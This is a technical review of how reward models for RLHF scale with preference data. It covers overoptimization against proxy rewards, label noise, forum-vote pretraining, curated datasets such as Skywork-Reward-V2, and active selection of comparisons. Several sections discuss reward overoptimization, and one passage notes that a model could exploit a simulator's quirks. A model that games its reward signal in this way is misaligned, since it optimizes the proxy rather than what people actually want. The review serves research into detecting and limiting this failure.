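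One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A reward model with 12 million parameters picked its favorite from larger and larger sets of answers. Out of 10 it picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold reward model at 0.48. Out of 100 it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold reward model at −0.34. A bigger search gives a small reward model more chances to find an answer that it wrongly likes. (Out of 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes, and the gold reward model scored that at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold reward model is right only by definition.)

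Single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow a smooth curve. To describe it, Gao and colleagues measured how far selection had moved the responses away from what the language model normally writes. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the log ratio in the RLHF penalty. For the best of $n$ samples it equals $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10 for 60,000. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

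$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning with PPO. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first and $\beta$ how soon it turns down. In the best-of-$n$ formula, the true reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ with a value of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the peak and puts it twice as far out. The researchers chose this formula after seeing runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted a run with 60,000.

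Larger reward models did better when trained on the same 90,000 comparisons. With PPO, $\alpha$ barely depended on the reward model's size, while $\beta$ shrank steadily as the model grew. A language model could therefore be optimized further against a larger reward model before the true reward fell. Using a larger language model to write the responses made little difference to how much optimization it took for the true reward to peak.

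None of these reward models was trained on noisy labels, so overoptimization doesn't require label noise. Random errors in the scores aren't enough to cause it either. Suppose a reward model's score equals the true reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a higher score then raises the true reward by half a point per point of score, so the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward during overoptimization mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model will keep favoring length after it has stopped helping.

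### Slow learning from clean labels

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size hardly improved on the loss from guessing, $\log 2\approx 0.693$. Gao and colleagues measured a loss of 0.686 after 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000. A well-calibrated reward model with those losses would match at most about 56% and 64% of the labels, respectively. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684 and left the true reward of the selected responses unchanged, so the reward models were limited by data rather than training time.

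The threshold of 2,000 comparisons is probably not a general minimum. Larger reward models needed about as many comparisons as small ones before they began to improve. This finding contradicted other internal results at OpenAI, and the researchers warn that it may be an artifact of their set-up. Past the threshold, every reward model improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. More data also raised the true reward of the selected responses and reduced overoptimization.

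Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the experiment with open models. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, and they trained reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on labels for responses to about 46,000 prompts. They flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the data and left the other clean. They report a single range of validation accuracy, 60% to 75%, for all of these models.

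That range is close to the rates at which human annotators agree, but the ceiling was 100% for the models trained and presumably tested on clean labels. The size of the networks, the amount of data or the difficulty of the pairs must have limited their accuracy. If the labels had come from people, a reader would probably have blamed disagreement. An accuracy near the human agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that disagreement is the limit, even in a dataset where people do disagree.

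### A limit that doesn't depend on label quality

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, three researchers at MIT derive a reason for gains to slow down even with perfect labels. In their model, the true rewards of a large set of possible responses are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A developer sees labels for $M$ comparisons and then picks a response.

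$M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. The labels carry no information about any other responses, which are on average no better than a random pick. So the developer can't beat the best of the $2M$ responses in the data. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

The proof is short. Let $Z$ be the amount by which the best of $N$ responses exceeds the average reward, or zero if none does. For any positive number $t$,

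$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big]\;\le\;1+N e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}\;\le\;(1+N)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The first step holds because the exponential function is convex. The second replaces the largest of the $N$ terms with the sum of all of them. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Z]\;\le\;\frac{\log(1+N)}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the value of $t$ that makes the right side smallest turns it into $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+N)}$. With $N=2M$, the limit grows like $\sqrt{\log M}$. It is about $3.8\sigma$ for 600 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ for 300,000, so 500 times as many comparisons raise it by only 37%.

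This formula has no term for label noise, so the limit would be the same even if the developer knew the true reward of every response in the data.

A similar argument limits the gain from searching. If selection can move the responses by a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good the reward model is. Together, the two limits imply that the gain grows at most like $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,K\}}$. This suggests increasing $K$ in proportion to $\log M$, since searching further than the data supports risks overoptimization.

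The MIT researchers also show that a developer can get close to the limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the developer can compare every pair among 774 responses and so rank them all. Since $\log 774$ is half of $\log 600{,}000$, the best of the 774 comes within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the limit. With noisy labels, the developer can rank each response by the share of its 773 comparisons that it won. Random errors average out over so many comparisons, so the gain still grows like $\sqrt{\log M}$, though it may take more data to see this.

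The theory's weak point is that it treats the rewards as independent. Reward models are worth training because they normally generalize from a comparison to similar responses that nobody has compared. The theory allows for this only indirectly, by letting the same response be a candidate answer to several prompts. If each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$, then $2pM$ replaces $2M$. But the accompanying experiments tested on new prompts and new responses, so a reward model that couldn't generalize would have gained nothing. The theory is therefore better read as an analogy for how reward models learn than as a description.

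### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

For those experiments, a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled responses to 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, about a third of them on coding. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 other prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average true reward that best-of-$N$ selection reached at any $N$ up to 8,192.

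This peak reward grew as the theory predicts. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model and clean labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The results were nearly the same when the researchers replaced best-of-$N$ with exponential tilting, which gives higher-scoring responses more weight without discarding the rest.

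A curve in $\log M$, which would mean a constant gain per doubling of comparisons, fitted the 0.6-billion-parameter model about equally well, at 99.0%. This is unsurprising, because the two curves, if given the same endpoints, differ by at most about 4% of the total rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. On clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the larger reward models better, by a small but statistically significant margin. Under $\sqrt{\log M}$, the gain per doubling at 300,000 comparisons is still about 70% of the gain at 600.

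The good fit is also weak evidence for the theory behind the law. On the four test prompts that the researchers examined in detail, the gold scores were not normally distributed and had longer tails on the low side. The law still fit, but many other slowly bending curves probably would have too. The slow growth is the finding that matters for preference data, whichever formula describes it best.

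To test the effect of noise, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to draw new labels for the same pairs and retrained the two smaller reward models. Of the sampled labels, 33.6% differed from the clean ones, so an oracle with access to every gold score would match only 66.4% of them. The bounds on the accuracy ceiling imply that two such labels for the same pair would agree between 55% and 66% of the time, which makes them roughly as noisy as the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers, or noisier.

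The slow growth had the same form with noisy labels as with clean ones. With noise, the share of variation explained by $\sqrt{\log M}$ fell from 99.2% to 95.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 98.9% to 96.3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. For the smaller model with noisy labels, $\log M$ explained slightly more, at 95.4%.

Slow growth can therefore occur without noisy labels. This undermines one way of telling the two readings of a small dataset apart, which takes a slow climb as a sign of noise and a plateau as a sign of a simple signal. The results also count against the strong form of the simple-signal reading. If a few thousand comparisons had taught the reward models everything about the gold preference, the peak reward should have stopped rising long before 300,000.

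It is unclear how far this carries over to accuracy, because the experiment measured the reward of selected responses. Picking the best of several thousand responses depends on ranking the very best ones correctly, which accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly reflects. The reward from selection also grows slowly even with a perfect reward model, since each doubling of the candidates adds less than the one before. The losses Gao and colleagues measured are closer to accuracy, and they also improved slowly on clean labels, but the published comparison covers only two doublings at the low end.

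The larger datasets also covered more prompts and allowed more training. Each prompt supplied 300 pairs, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. Each training update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest 500. Part of the growth may come from wider coverage or longer training. The repeated passes at OpenAI suggest that training time matters little, though they involved different networks and data. Growth might have flattened much sooner in an experiment that added labels to a fixed set of prompts.

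The gold reward model also acts as a single annotator with consistent preferences, and it is the same general kind of network as the models that learned from it. Human preferences could be more complex than its scores, or vary between people in ways that no single score captures. The MIT researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### What noise still costs

Noise can lower a curve without changing its shape. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured how much noise lowers performance. (This is a different Gao, at Google.) The researchers used a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters to label pairs of summaries and chat replies, added noise to the labels at rates from 5% to 50%, and trained a language model on them with DPO. They then measured how often the gold reward model preferred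 the trained model's responses to those from before training.

At noise rates below 30%, each additional ten points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, each additional ten points lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The formula for how many more labels are needed to offset noise, $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, also rises faster at high noise rates. Going from 20% to 30% noise multiplies the labels needed by 2.25, and going from 40% to 45% multiplies them by 4. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse when the labels were completely random.

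Gao, Alon and Metzler also compared different kinds of noise. Random flips affect clear and close pairs equally, while labels drawn with the Bradley–Terry formula are wrong mostly on close pairs, where mistakes should matter less. At the same noise rate, however, the damage didn't differ significantly. This somewhat supports experiments that flip random labels in human datasets, even though real disagreement falls mostly on close pairs.

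Noise also makes overoptimization start sooner. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models on 10,000 pairs labeled by people or by language models simulating them. With human labels, the responses improved and then got worse as optimization pushed the reward model's score higher. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, which gave nearly the same answer every time, the responses kept improving. Using 13 different simulated annotators and flipping 25% of their labels reproduced the human pattern. The flips mattered most, and flipping only 17.5% of the labels did not cause the decline.

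Coste and colleagues also had trouble seeing overoptimization with clean labels, even when they picked the best of 12,500 responses. The OpenAI experiment did produce it, but with searches up to 60,000 responses and some much smaller reward models. A developer who tests a method only on a perfectly consistent simulated annotator may therefore greatly overestimate how hard they can safely optimize with human labels.

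It is easy to simulate the wrong amount of noise. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels because human annotators often disagree about 25% of the time, but this treats the disagreement rate as the noise rate. If every pair of responses were equally contested, flipping about 15% of the labels would have been enough to make two simulated annotators disagree 25% of the time.

Combining several reward models can repair part of the damage without new labels. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the comparisons. They then selected responses by the lowest of the five scores. Compared with using one reward model, this and similar ways of combining the scores raised the true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Some of the error that seems to come from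 a shortage of data therefore comes from random variation between training runs, and noisy labels make that error worse.

Finally, Dubois and colleagues had people judge language models trained with PPO on each kind of label. The table shows the share of comparisons each model won against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and how often a single label of each kind differed from the majority of three others.

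| Labels used in training | Departures from the majority | Win rate judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | – | 44% |
| Simulated annotators with 25% flips | 43% | 43% |
| A single GPT-4 prompt | 10% | 50% |
| Human annotators | 35% | 55% |

Ten thousand very noisy simulated labels did not improve the starting model, but the far more consistent GPT-4 labels did. Human labels gave the best result, although they were more than three times as noisy as GPT-4's. The comparison favored human labels because the crowdworkers who judged the models came from the same small pool as those who had labeled the training pairs. Even so, a noisy label from the people a model is meant to please can be more useful than a consistent label from someone else.

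## Ten thousand careful labels against millions of collected pairs

In 2024 Nvidia released HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs that trained annotators had rated under close supervision. A year later, two other groups trained reward models on 15 million and 26 million pairs gathered from public sources. Both groups also trained on HelpSteer2 and tested on the same Chatbot Arena votes, so their results show how much reward models improve with more than a thousand times as much data.

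HelpSteer2's annotators rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the annotators followed specific guidelines, that several people judged the same material, and that their consensus was used to check quality. This check probably raises the accuracy ceiling, because contested pairs are the most likely to fail it. The five ratings are partly redundant, since helpfulness, correctness and coherence were strongly correlated with each other, and complexity and verbosity were both correlated with response length.

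HelpSteer2 no longer gives leading results by itself. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public datasets and averaged each model's scores over seven benchmarks. The model trained on HelpSteer2 averaged 63.6, and the one trained on its successor, HelpSteer3, averaged 68.2. Training on all the datasets combined gave 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

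### Votes from a public forum

Developers can collect forum votes for free, which makes preference pretraining possible. They first train a reward model on millions of these public votes, then fine-tune it on a small set of human comparisons. Anthropic researchers proposed the method in 2021 and showed that it reduces the number of comparisons needed for fine-tuning. However, they had only about 5,000 human comparisons to try it on, and they tested on the same kind of data.

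Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, took their pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. (Wang also led the 2024 study that flipped labels in HH-RLHF.) For each question, they picked two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and treated the one with the higher count as chosen. In one pair, a beginner asks where to find freelance web development work. The chosen answer, with 11 votes, advises looking for small changes to existing websites, while the other, with 8, advises building a portfolio by making sample pages for friends.

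A reward model trained on pairs separated by only one or two votes matched 63.1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, while one trained on pairs separated by 11 or more matched 62.5%. A narrow lead seems a weak sign of what most readers prefer, so this result fits the finding that reward models tolerate noisy labels when they have enough of them. A wide margin may also depend more on how many people visited the page than on the answers.

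The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter network on HelpSteer2 and on two amounts of StackExchange data. The middle column shows the average across five tests in which one response is verifiably correct, such as math problems and code.

| Training data | Chatbot Arena votes | Tests with right answers | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 comparisons | 62.1% | 62.8% | 81.1% |
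| StackExchange, 800,000 pairs | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| StackExchange, 2 million pairs | 63.1% | 63.2% | 85.9% |

Seven thousand carefully labeled comparisons trained a reward model about as well as 800,000 forum pairs did, except on RewardBench. Adding another 1.2 million forum pairs barely changed how well the model predicted human votes.

The forum training also generalized surprisingly well. A reward model trained on 800,000 pairs from the mathematics site alone matched 62.9% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the same as one trained on all of StackExchange. This gives some support to the idea that the value signal is simple, since what makes a good answer about algebra evidently carries over to requests of all kinds. But later reward models matched many more of the same votes.

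### What 15 million pairs improved

Wang and colleagues then trained networks with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs, using each pair once. They called the result WorldPM and tracked its loss on 12 test sets not used in training.

Some tests use planted flaws: one response contains an inserted factual error, or a good answer is paired with a fluent one that is off topic or incomplete. On these tests, the loss fell as a power law for networks of every size, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage. More data evidently taught the networks to give less weight to fluency.

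Network size mattered more on the six tests with right answers. The smallest network improved on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter network improved slightly on two, simple programming and following instructions, but got worse on harder tests of code and graduate-level science. Only the largest improved on all six. This is consistent with the idea that a network must be able to solve a problem, or at least follow a solution, before it can learn from votes to prefer the correct answer.

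Three tests measured subjective preference, using votes from Chatbot Arena, labels from HelpSteer2, and GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness. On these tests, the loss soon stopped falling and in some cases rose. The smallest model did worse than the other two, but the 72-billion-parameter model had no clear advantage over the 7-billion-parameter one.

### Why the subjective curves stayed flat

Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to style. Early in training, the reward model chose correctly on 82% of forum pairs where people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. With more training, the first figure stayed about the same and the second slowly rose. As the model relied less on length, it agreed less with Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4, who often favor long, heavily formatted responses.

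To check this, the researchers measured each response's length and counted its lists, headings and bold phrases. They then fitted a regression that predicts the test labels from these features and the reward model's scores, so that a model would not be penalized for ignoring style. The correction made a substantial difference on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, and the difference grew with training. After the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the Chatbot Arena votes.

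Style can't be the whole explanation, though, because the curves still didn't fall with more data after the correction. The researchers call this an open question. The correction also hardly changed the results on HelpSteer2, where the curve was flat too.

A noise ceiling is the obvious alternative, since some votes are plainly unreliable. One Chatbot Arena user asked for a proof or disproof that if $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$, then $a+c$ divides $b+d$. One response gave a false proof, and the other gave a counterexample, in which 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The user voted for the false proof. WorldPM scored the counterexample higher, at 0.76 against −1.84, and the test counted this as an error.

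But the Chatbot Arena votes can't have a ceiling near 63%, because Liu and colleagues report an 8-billion-parameter reward model that matches 77.3% of the votes in the same test set. (The two groups obtained nearly the same result for an older reward model, 60.2% and 60.6%, so their figures are comparable.) If the ceiling were 77% and voters disagreed equally often on every pair, a model that matched the majority preference on four more pairs in every hundred would gain only about two points of measured accuracy. That gain would still be detectable, because the standard error with some 16,000 votes is about 0.4 points.

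Another result is hard to explain by noise. The researchers had WorldPM choose the best of 256 responses to each of a set of prompts, and language models judged the winners. When the judges were told to look for helpful, relevant and concise answers, results improved until about 10 million training pairs. When they were asked only which output was best from a human perspective, the 72-billion-parameter model peaked at 600,000 pairs. The two evaluations also used different prompts, but the large gap suggests that the plateau depends on the judge's instructions.

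More likely, StackExchange voters and Chatbot Arena visitors want somewhat different things, and length is only the easiest difference to measure. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, a reward model trained on a public release of 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes matched 69.4% of the test votes, compared with 61.5% for one trained on HelpSteer2 and 65.5% for one trained on all the public datasets combined. Adding other people's preferences therefore made the model worse at predicting what Arena visitors prefer. The model trained only on Arena votes had one of the lower averages across all seven benchmarks, 61.7, because most of them reward something other than what those visitors like.

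Researchers could separate the three explanations by collecting perhaps ten votes on each of a few thousand Chatbot Arena pairs and scoring successive versions of WorldPM against the majority. If noise had hidden the progress, later versions would agree with the majority more often than earlier ones. If style is responsible, the improvement should appear mainly among pairs whose responses have the same length and formatting. If the two groups have different tastes, accuracy should stay flat even on those pairs, but later versions should be more accurate than earlier ones after each is fine-tuned on the same small set of Chatbot Arena votes.

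### Pretraining helps most when labels are few

Wang and colleagues ran an experiment similar to that last one. They fine-tuned reward models on three datasets, starting either from WorldPM or from the ordinary language model it was built on. They describe all three datasets as human preference data, but language models labeled one of them, UltraFeedback. The table shows results for the 72-billion-parameter models without correction for style, with gains averaged over eight tests with right answers and three with planted flaws.

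| Fine-tuning data | Chatbot Arena votes, without and with WorldPM | Average gain, right answers | Average gain, planted flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 | 62.2% → 65.5% | 5.1 points | 6.3 points |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 | 62.1% → 64.5% | 3.4 points | 1.0 point |
| RLHFlow mixture, 800,000 | 67.6% → 68.3% | 1.0 point | −0.5 points |

The paper reports relative gains, which are larger than the differences in percentage points. For example, it gives the rise on HelpSteer2 from 62.2% to 65.5% as a gain of 5.3%.

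Pretraining on forum votes therefore improved results on human votes, even though WorldPM's own curve on human votes was flat. It closed about three-fifths of the gap between the reward model trained on HelpSteer2 and the one trained on 800,000 comparisons. Pretraining had apparently trained the network to detect qualities that people generally care about, and 7,000 careful labels were enough to adjust how much each quality should count. With 800,000 comparisons, the network could learn most of this without the forum votes.

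UltraFeedback has 14 times as many comparisons as HelpSteer2 but gave the same accuracy on human votes. The number of comparisons is a poor guide to a dataset's usefulness when the labels come from different sources.

Most of the benefit came from the first 5 million forum pairs. Versions of WorldPM trained on 10 and 15 million pairs improved further on tests with right answers, while results on subjective tests fluctuated around a slight upward trend. The researchers also started the reward model for their own RLHF training from WorldPM. This raised the resulting language model's score from 56.6 to 64.5 on their internal coding test and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing, but only from 90.9 to 91.0 on Alpaca Eval, a public benchmark.

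### Filtering 40 million pairs

Wang and colleagues tried to clean their forum data by discarding pairs on which an existing reward model disagreed with the votes. This helped a lot on Quora, another question-and-answer site, but only a little on StackExchange. A reward model trained on the discarded StackExchange pairs matched about 38% of the Chatbot Arena votes, so its reversed choices would have matched 62%, nearly as many as a model trained on the kept pairs. They concluded that this filtering mostly passes on the filtering model's own preferences, and they left the forum data as it was.

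Liu and colleagues, at Skywork AI, used a filter that people had helped to build. They began with 40 million preference pairs that others had already published, from more than 40 sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses written by language models, and many of the labels come from language models too. The filtering took place in two stages. The first ran for eight rounds and produced about a million labeled pairs:

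1. Language models describe each pair. They note the type of task, whether it has an objective answer and how controversial it is, then list what a good response needs and write instructions for judging it.
2. People verify some of the pairs. They must check factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They may consult language models on other points, but they make the final decision themselves, and they discard pairs they can't decide. Their choices are the "gold" labels.
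3. The researchers train a reward model on labels from language models, called "silver" labels, and test it against the gold ones.
4. For each gold pair the reward model gets wrong, the software retrieves up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. It retrieves fewer when the reward model was right and confident: four if the model gave the correct choice a 60% chance, one if it gave 90%.
5. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with up to eight similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Each model answers repeatedly, and the answers are combined by vote into new silver labels.

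In the second stage, which was automated, the researchers trained another reward model on gold labels alone. From the remaining millions of pairs, they kept those whose original label agreed with this gold-trained model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language-model judges. This left 26 million pairs in all, on which they trained reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

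The final dataset has more than 200 pairs for every one that a person verified. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total. At the stated price of $0.10 to $0.70 each, the labels cost roughly $8,000 to $82,000.

### Quantity without curation

Liu and colleagues repeated the first stage with different treatments of the same growing pool to test whether quantity or curation was responsible for the results. The figures are average benchmark scores.

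| Treatment of the pool | At the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by machine only | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, with rejected labels flipped and added back | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding 12 million more pairs with their original labels then brought no improvement over the starting model, but the same stage brought the largest gains of all when the labels were curated. Curated data was also useful in small amounts. In an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

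Flipping labels added four points when people had guided the filter and 0.3 points otherwise. Human judges who reviewed a sample of the second stage's decisions agreed with 92% of the flips. They agreed with only 57% of the flips from the group's previous 8-billion-parameter reward model, little better than chance. This helps explain why earlier attempts at flipping gave mixed results.

However, human attention alone did not clearly improve the score. In a separate experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average from 71.0 to 71.4, which is within the variation between samples. Giving them the machine-written descriptions raised it to 72.1, and adding search engines and the rest of the protocol raised it to 74.2.

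This makes the results harder to use as evidence about label noise. Asking more people and taking a majority vote would fix noise, whereas a search engine lets an annotator catch an error that most people would miss. Without checking, people could prefer a confident false proof to a correct one often enough for the false proof to win the vote. Part of the gain from curation therefore comes from measuring what people would endorse after checking instead of what they like at a glance.

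Annotators also gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs. About three-quarters of the curated pairs are objective, and about three-quarters are uncontroversial. Annotators without the tools matched the gold labels on 76% of subjective pairs and 81% of objective ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences. In early experiments, they also found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting. Wu's reward models likewise relied more on length as their labels became less informative.

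The improvement carried over to training. A language model based on Llama 3.1 scored an average of 33.2 on four benchmarks after instruction tuning. Reinforcement learning lowered this to 31.6 with Skywork's previous 8-billion-parameter reward model and raised it to 40.9 with the new one of the same size.

### How well reward models predict single votes

The Chatbot Arena test lets us compare reward models built in very different ways. In the table, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B is Nvidia's reward model from the follow-up to HelpSteer2.

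| Reward model | Main preference data | Votes matched |
|---|---|---|
| Single-dataset model by Liu and colleagues | HelpSteer2 | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | Follow-up to HelpSteer2 | 64.2% |
| WorldPM, 72 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 15 million forum pairs, then 800,000 comparisons | 68.3% |
| Single-dataset model by Liu and colleagues | 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters | 26 million curated pairs | 70.6% |
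| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters | 26 million curated pairs | 77.3% |

A version of the last model that was also trained on flipped labels reached 79.8%, compared with 75.7% for a panel of the language models used to help with the labeling.

The two Skywork models have the same size and training data, yet their scores differ by almost seven points. At the one point per doubling of data that Anthropic and OpenAI measured, that gap equals the gain from more than 100 times as much data. The underlying language model evidently still matters a great deal, even after training on 26 million pairs. Leaked test data could also favor one model over the other, although Liu and colleagues removed training pairs that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a test prompt, and a stricter check later found no further overlap.

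*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used an internal reward model from Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena. The model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on over five million human preference pairs. The paper's evaluation method reproduced the reward model's preferences 68% to 81% of the time across coding, math, specialist knowledge and everyday questions, and the researchers describe the reward model's agreement with held-out human votes as comparable. Arena's model predicted human votes better than the Qwen3-based Skywork model in all four areas. Both models were tested only on votes with a clear winner, which makes the task easier than predicting every vote.

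The voters' agreement rate can't be calculated from such data because visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on responses to their own prompts, so a pair normally receives a single vote. But the reward models' accuracy sets a lower limit on that rate. If a model matches 77.3% of single votes, the ceiling must be at least that high, and the bounds that link the ceiling to the agreement rate then imply that two visitors would agree on at least 65% of pairs. If leaked data inflated that score and 70.6% is more trustworthy, the limit drops to about 58%. The actual agreement rate could be much higher than either limit, in which case even the best of these models would be far below the ceiling.

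## Choosing which comparisons to ask about

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on whichever two responses the site shows them. Most developers collect comparisons similarly, sampling two responses to a prompt and asking which is better, without checking whether the answer would improve the reward model. A learning curve built on such pairs could flatten because the new pairs are uninformative, even if annotators could still provide useful information about other pairs.

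*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), is the main test of this idea. It compared four ways of collecting labels, starting from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been instruction-tuned but not trained with RLHF, and using 200,000 prompts on subjects from coding to reading comprehension. A simulator made all the choices between responses in place of human annotators. It scored both responses with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, then picked one at random, with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model gives for those scores.

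The simulator also compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. A trained model's win rate was the simulator's average probability of preferring that model's answers.

| Method | Who writes the responses | When training happens | Which pair the simulator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after all the labels are in | Random |
| Periodic | The latest retrained model | From scratch after every 25,600 labels | Random |
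| Online | The current model | A small update after every 64 labels | Random, out of 16 responses |
| Information-directed | The current model | A small update after every 64 labels | The most informative, out of 16 responses |

Earlier online methods tended to collapse after some number of updates. In the DeepMind set-up, a response gets a training signal equal to its predicted chance of beating the other response in its pair, minus one half. If that chance is 70%, the response gets +0.2 and the other gets −0.2. The researchers prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal.

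### Uncertainty that a label can resolve

Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs. To choose among them, the information-directed method adds 100 small networks, or heads, to the reward model. Each head scores a response from the same internal representation, and is the sum of a network trained on the labels and a fixed random one. Training brings the heads' scores closer together on responses like those already labeled, while the random parts tend to keep the scores different elsewhere. The method selects the pair for which the heads' predicted choice probabilities vary most.

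Choosing pairs by the variance of the heads' predictions works better than choosing the pair whose average prediction is closest to 50%, though the latter is simpler. If all 100 heads predict that people would split evenly, the variance is 0 and another label is practically a coin flip. If half the heads predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and one label gives about half a bit of information on which half is right. The method can therefore avoid requesting labels for pairs already predicted to divide annotators.

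In one of the paper's examples, the task is to label a comment as negative or positive without giving reasons. The comment says that about 20% of our water intake comes from foods such as lettuce, cucumbers and berries. The heads varied least on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a choice would reveal at most a preference in wording. The heads varied most on "positive" and "Neutral", which are different answers.

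The heads had not been trained on any labels when these pairs were selected. Their predictions differed only because they were random networks applied to the pretrained model's representation, which evidently places the two positive answers close together and "Neutral" further away. So early in training, the method mostly selects responses that differ in meaning. Later, it also uses what the heads have learned from the labels, and it stops selecting pairs with an obvious winner.

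### Twenty thousand labels against two hundred thousand

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. An independent review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, notes that the periodic and plain online methods helped but didn't close the gap. The periodic method could not have closed it at 20,000 labels, because it is identical to the offline method until its first retraining at 25,600.

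All four methods questioned the same simulated annotator, whose answers followed the same rule for noise. The offline curve's slow rise therefore didn't mean that this annotator had little left to tell. By the same reasoning, a flat curve for passively collected human labels doesn't show that people have no more to tell. (The $\sqrt{\log M}$ law for fixed datasets doesn't contradict this, since it assumes that all the responses come from one unchanging source.)

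These results are win rates of language models, and they don't measure how much more accurate the reward models became. They also depend on one simulator for both training and judging, so a language model could raise its win rate by learning to exploit the simulator's quirks. Saving labels also takes more computation. The online methods generate 32 responses for every label, 16 from which to choose the comparison and 16 to another prompt for training the language model.

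### The projected thousandfold gain

The paper also projects that a million labels collected this way would match a billion collected offline. Nobody has measured that thousandfold gain. It comes from fitting each method's win rate with

$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. A billion labels is 5,000 times more than the offline experiment used.

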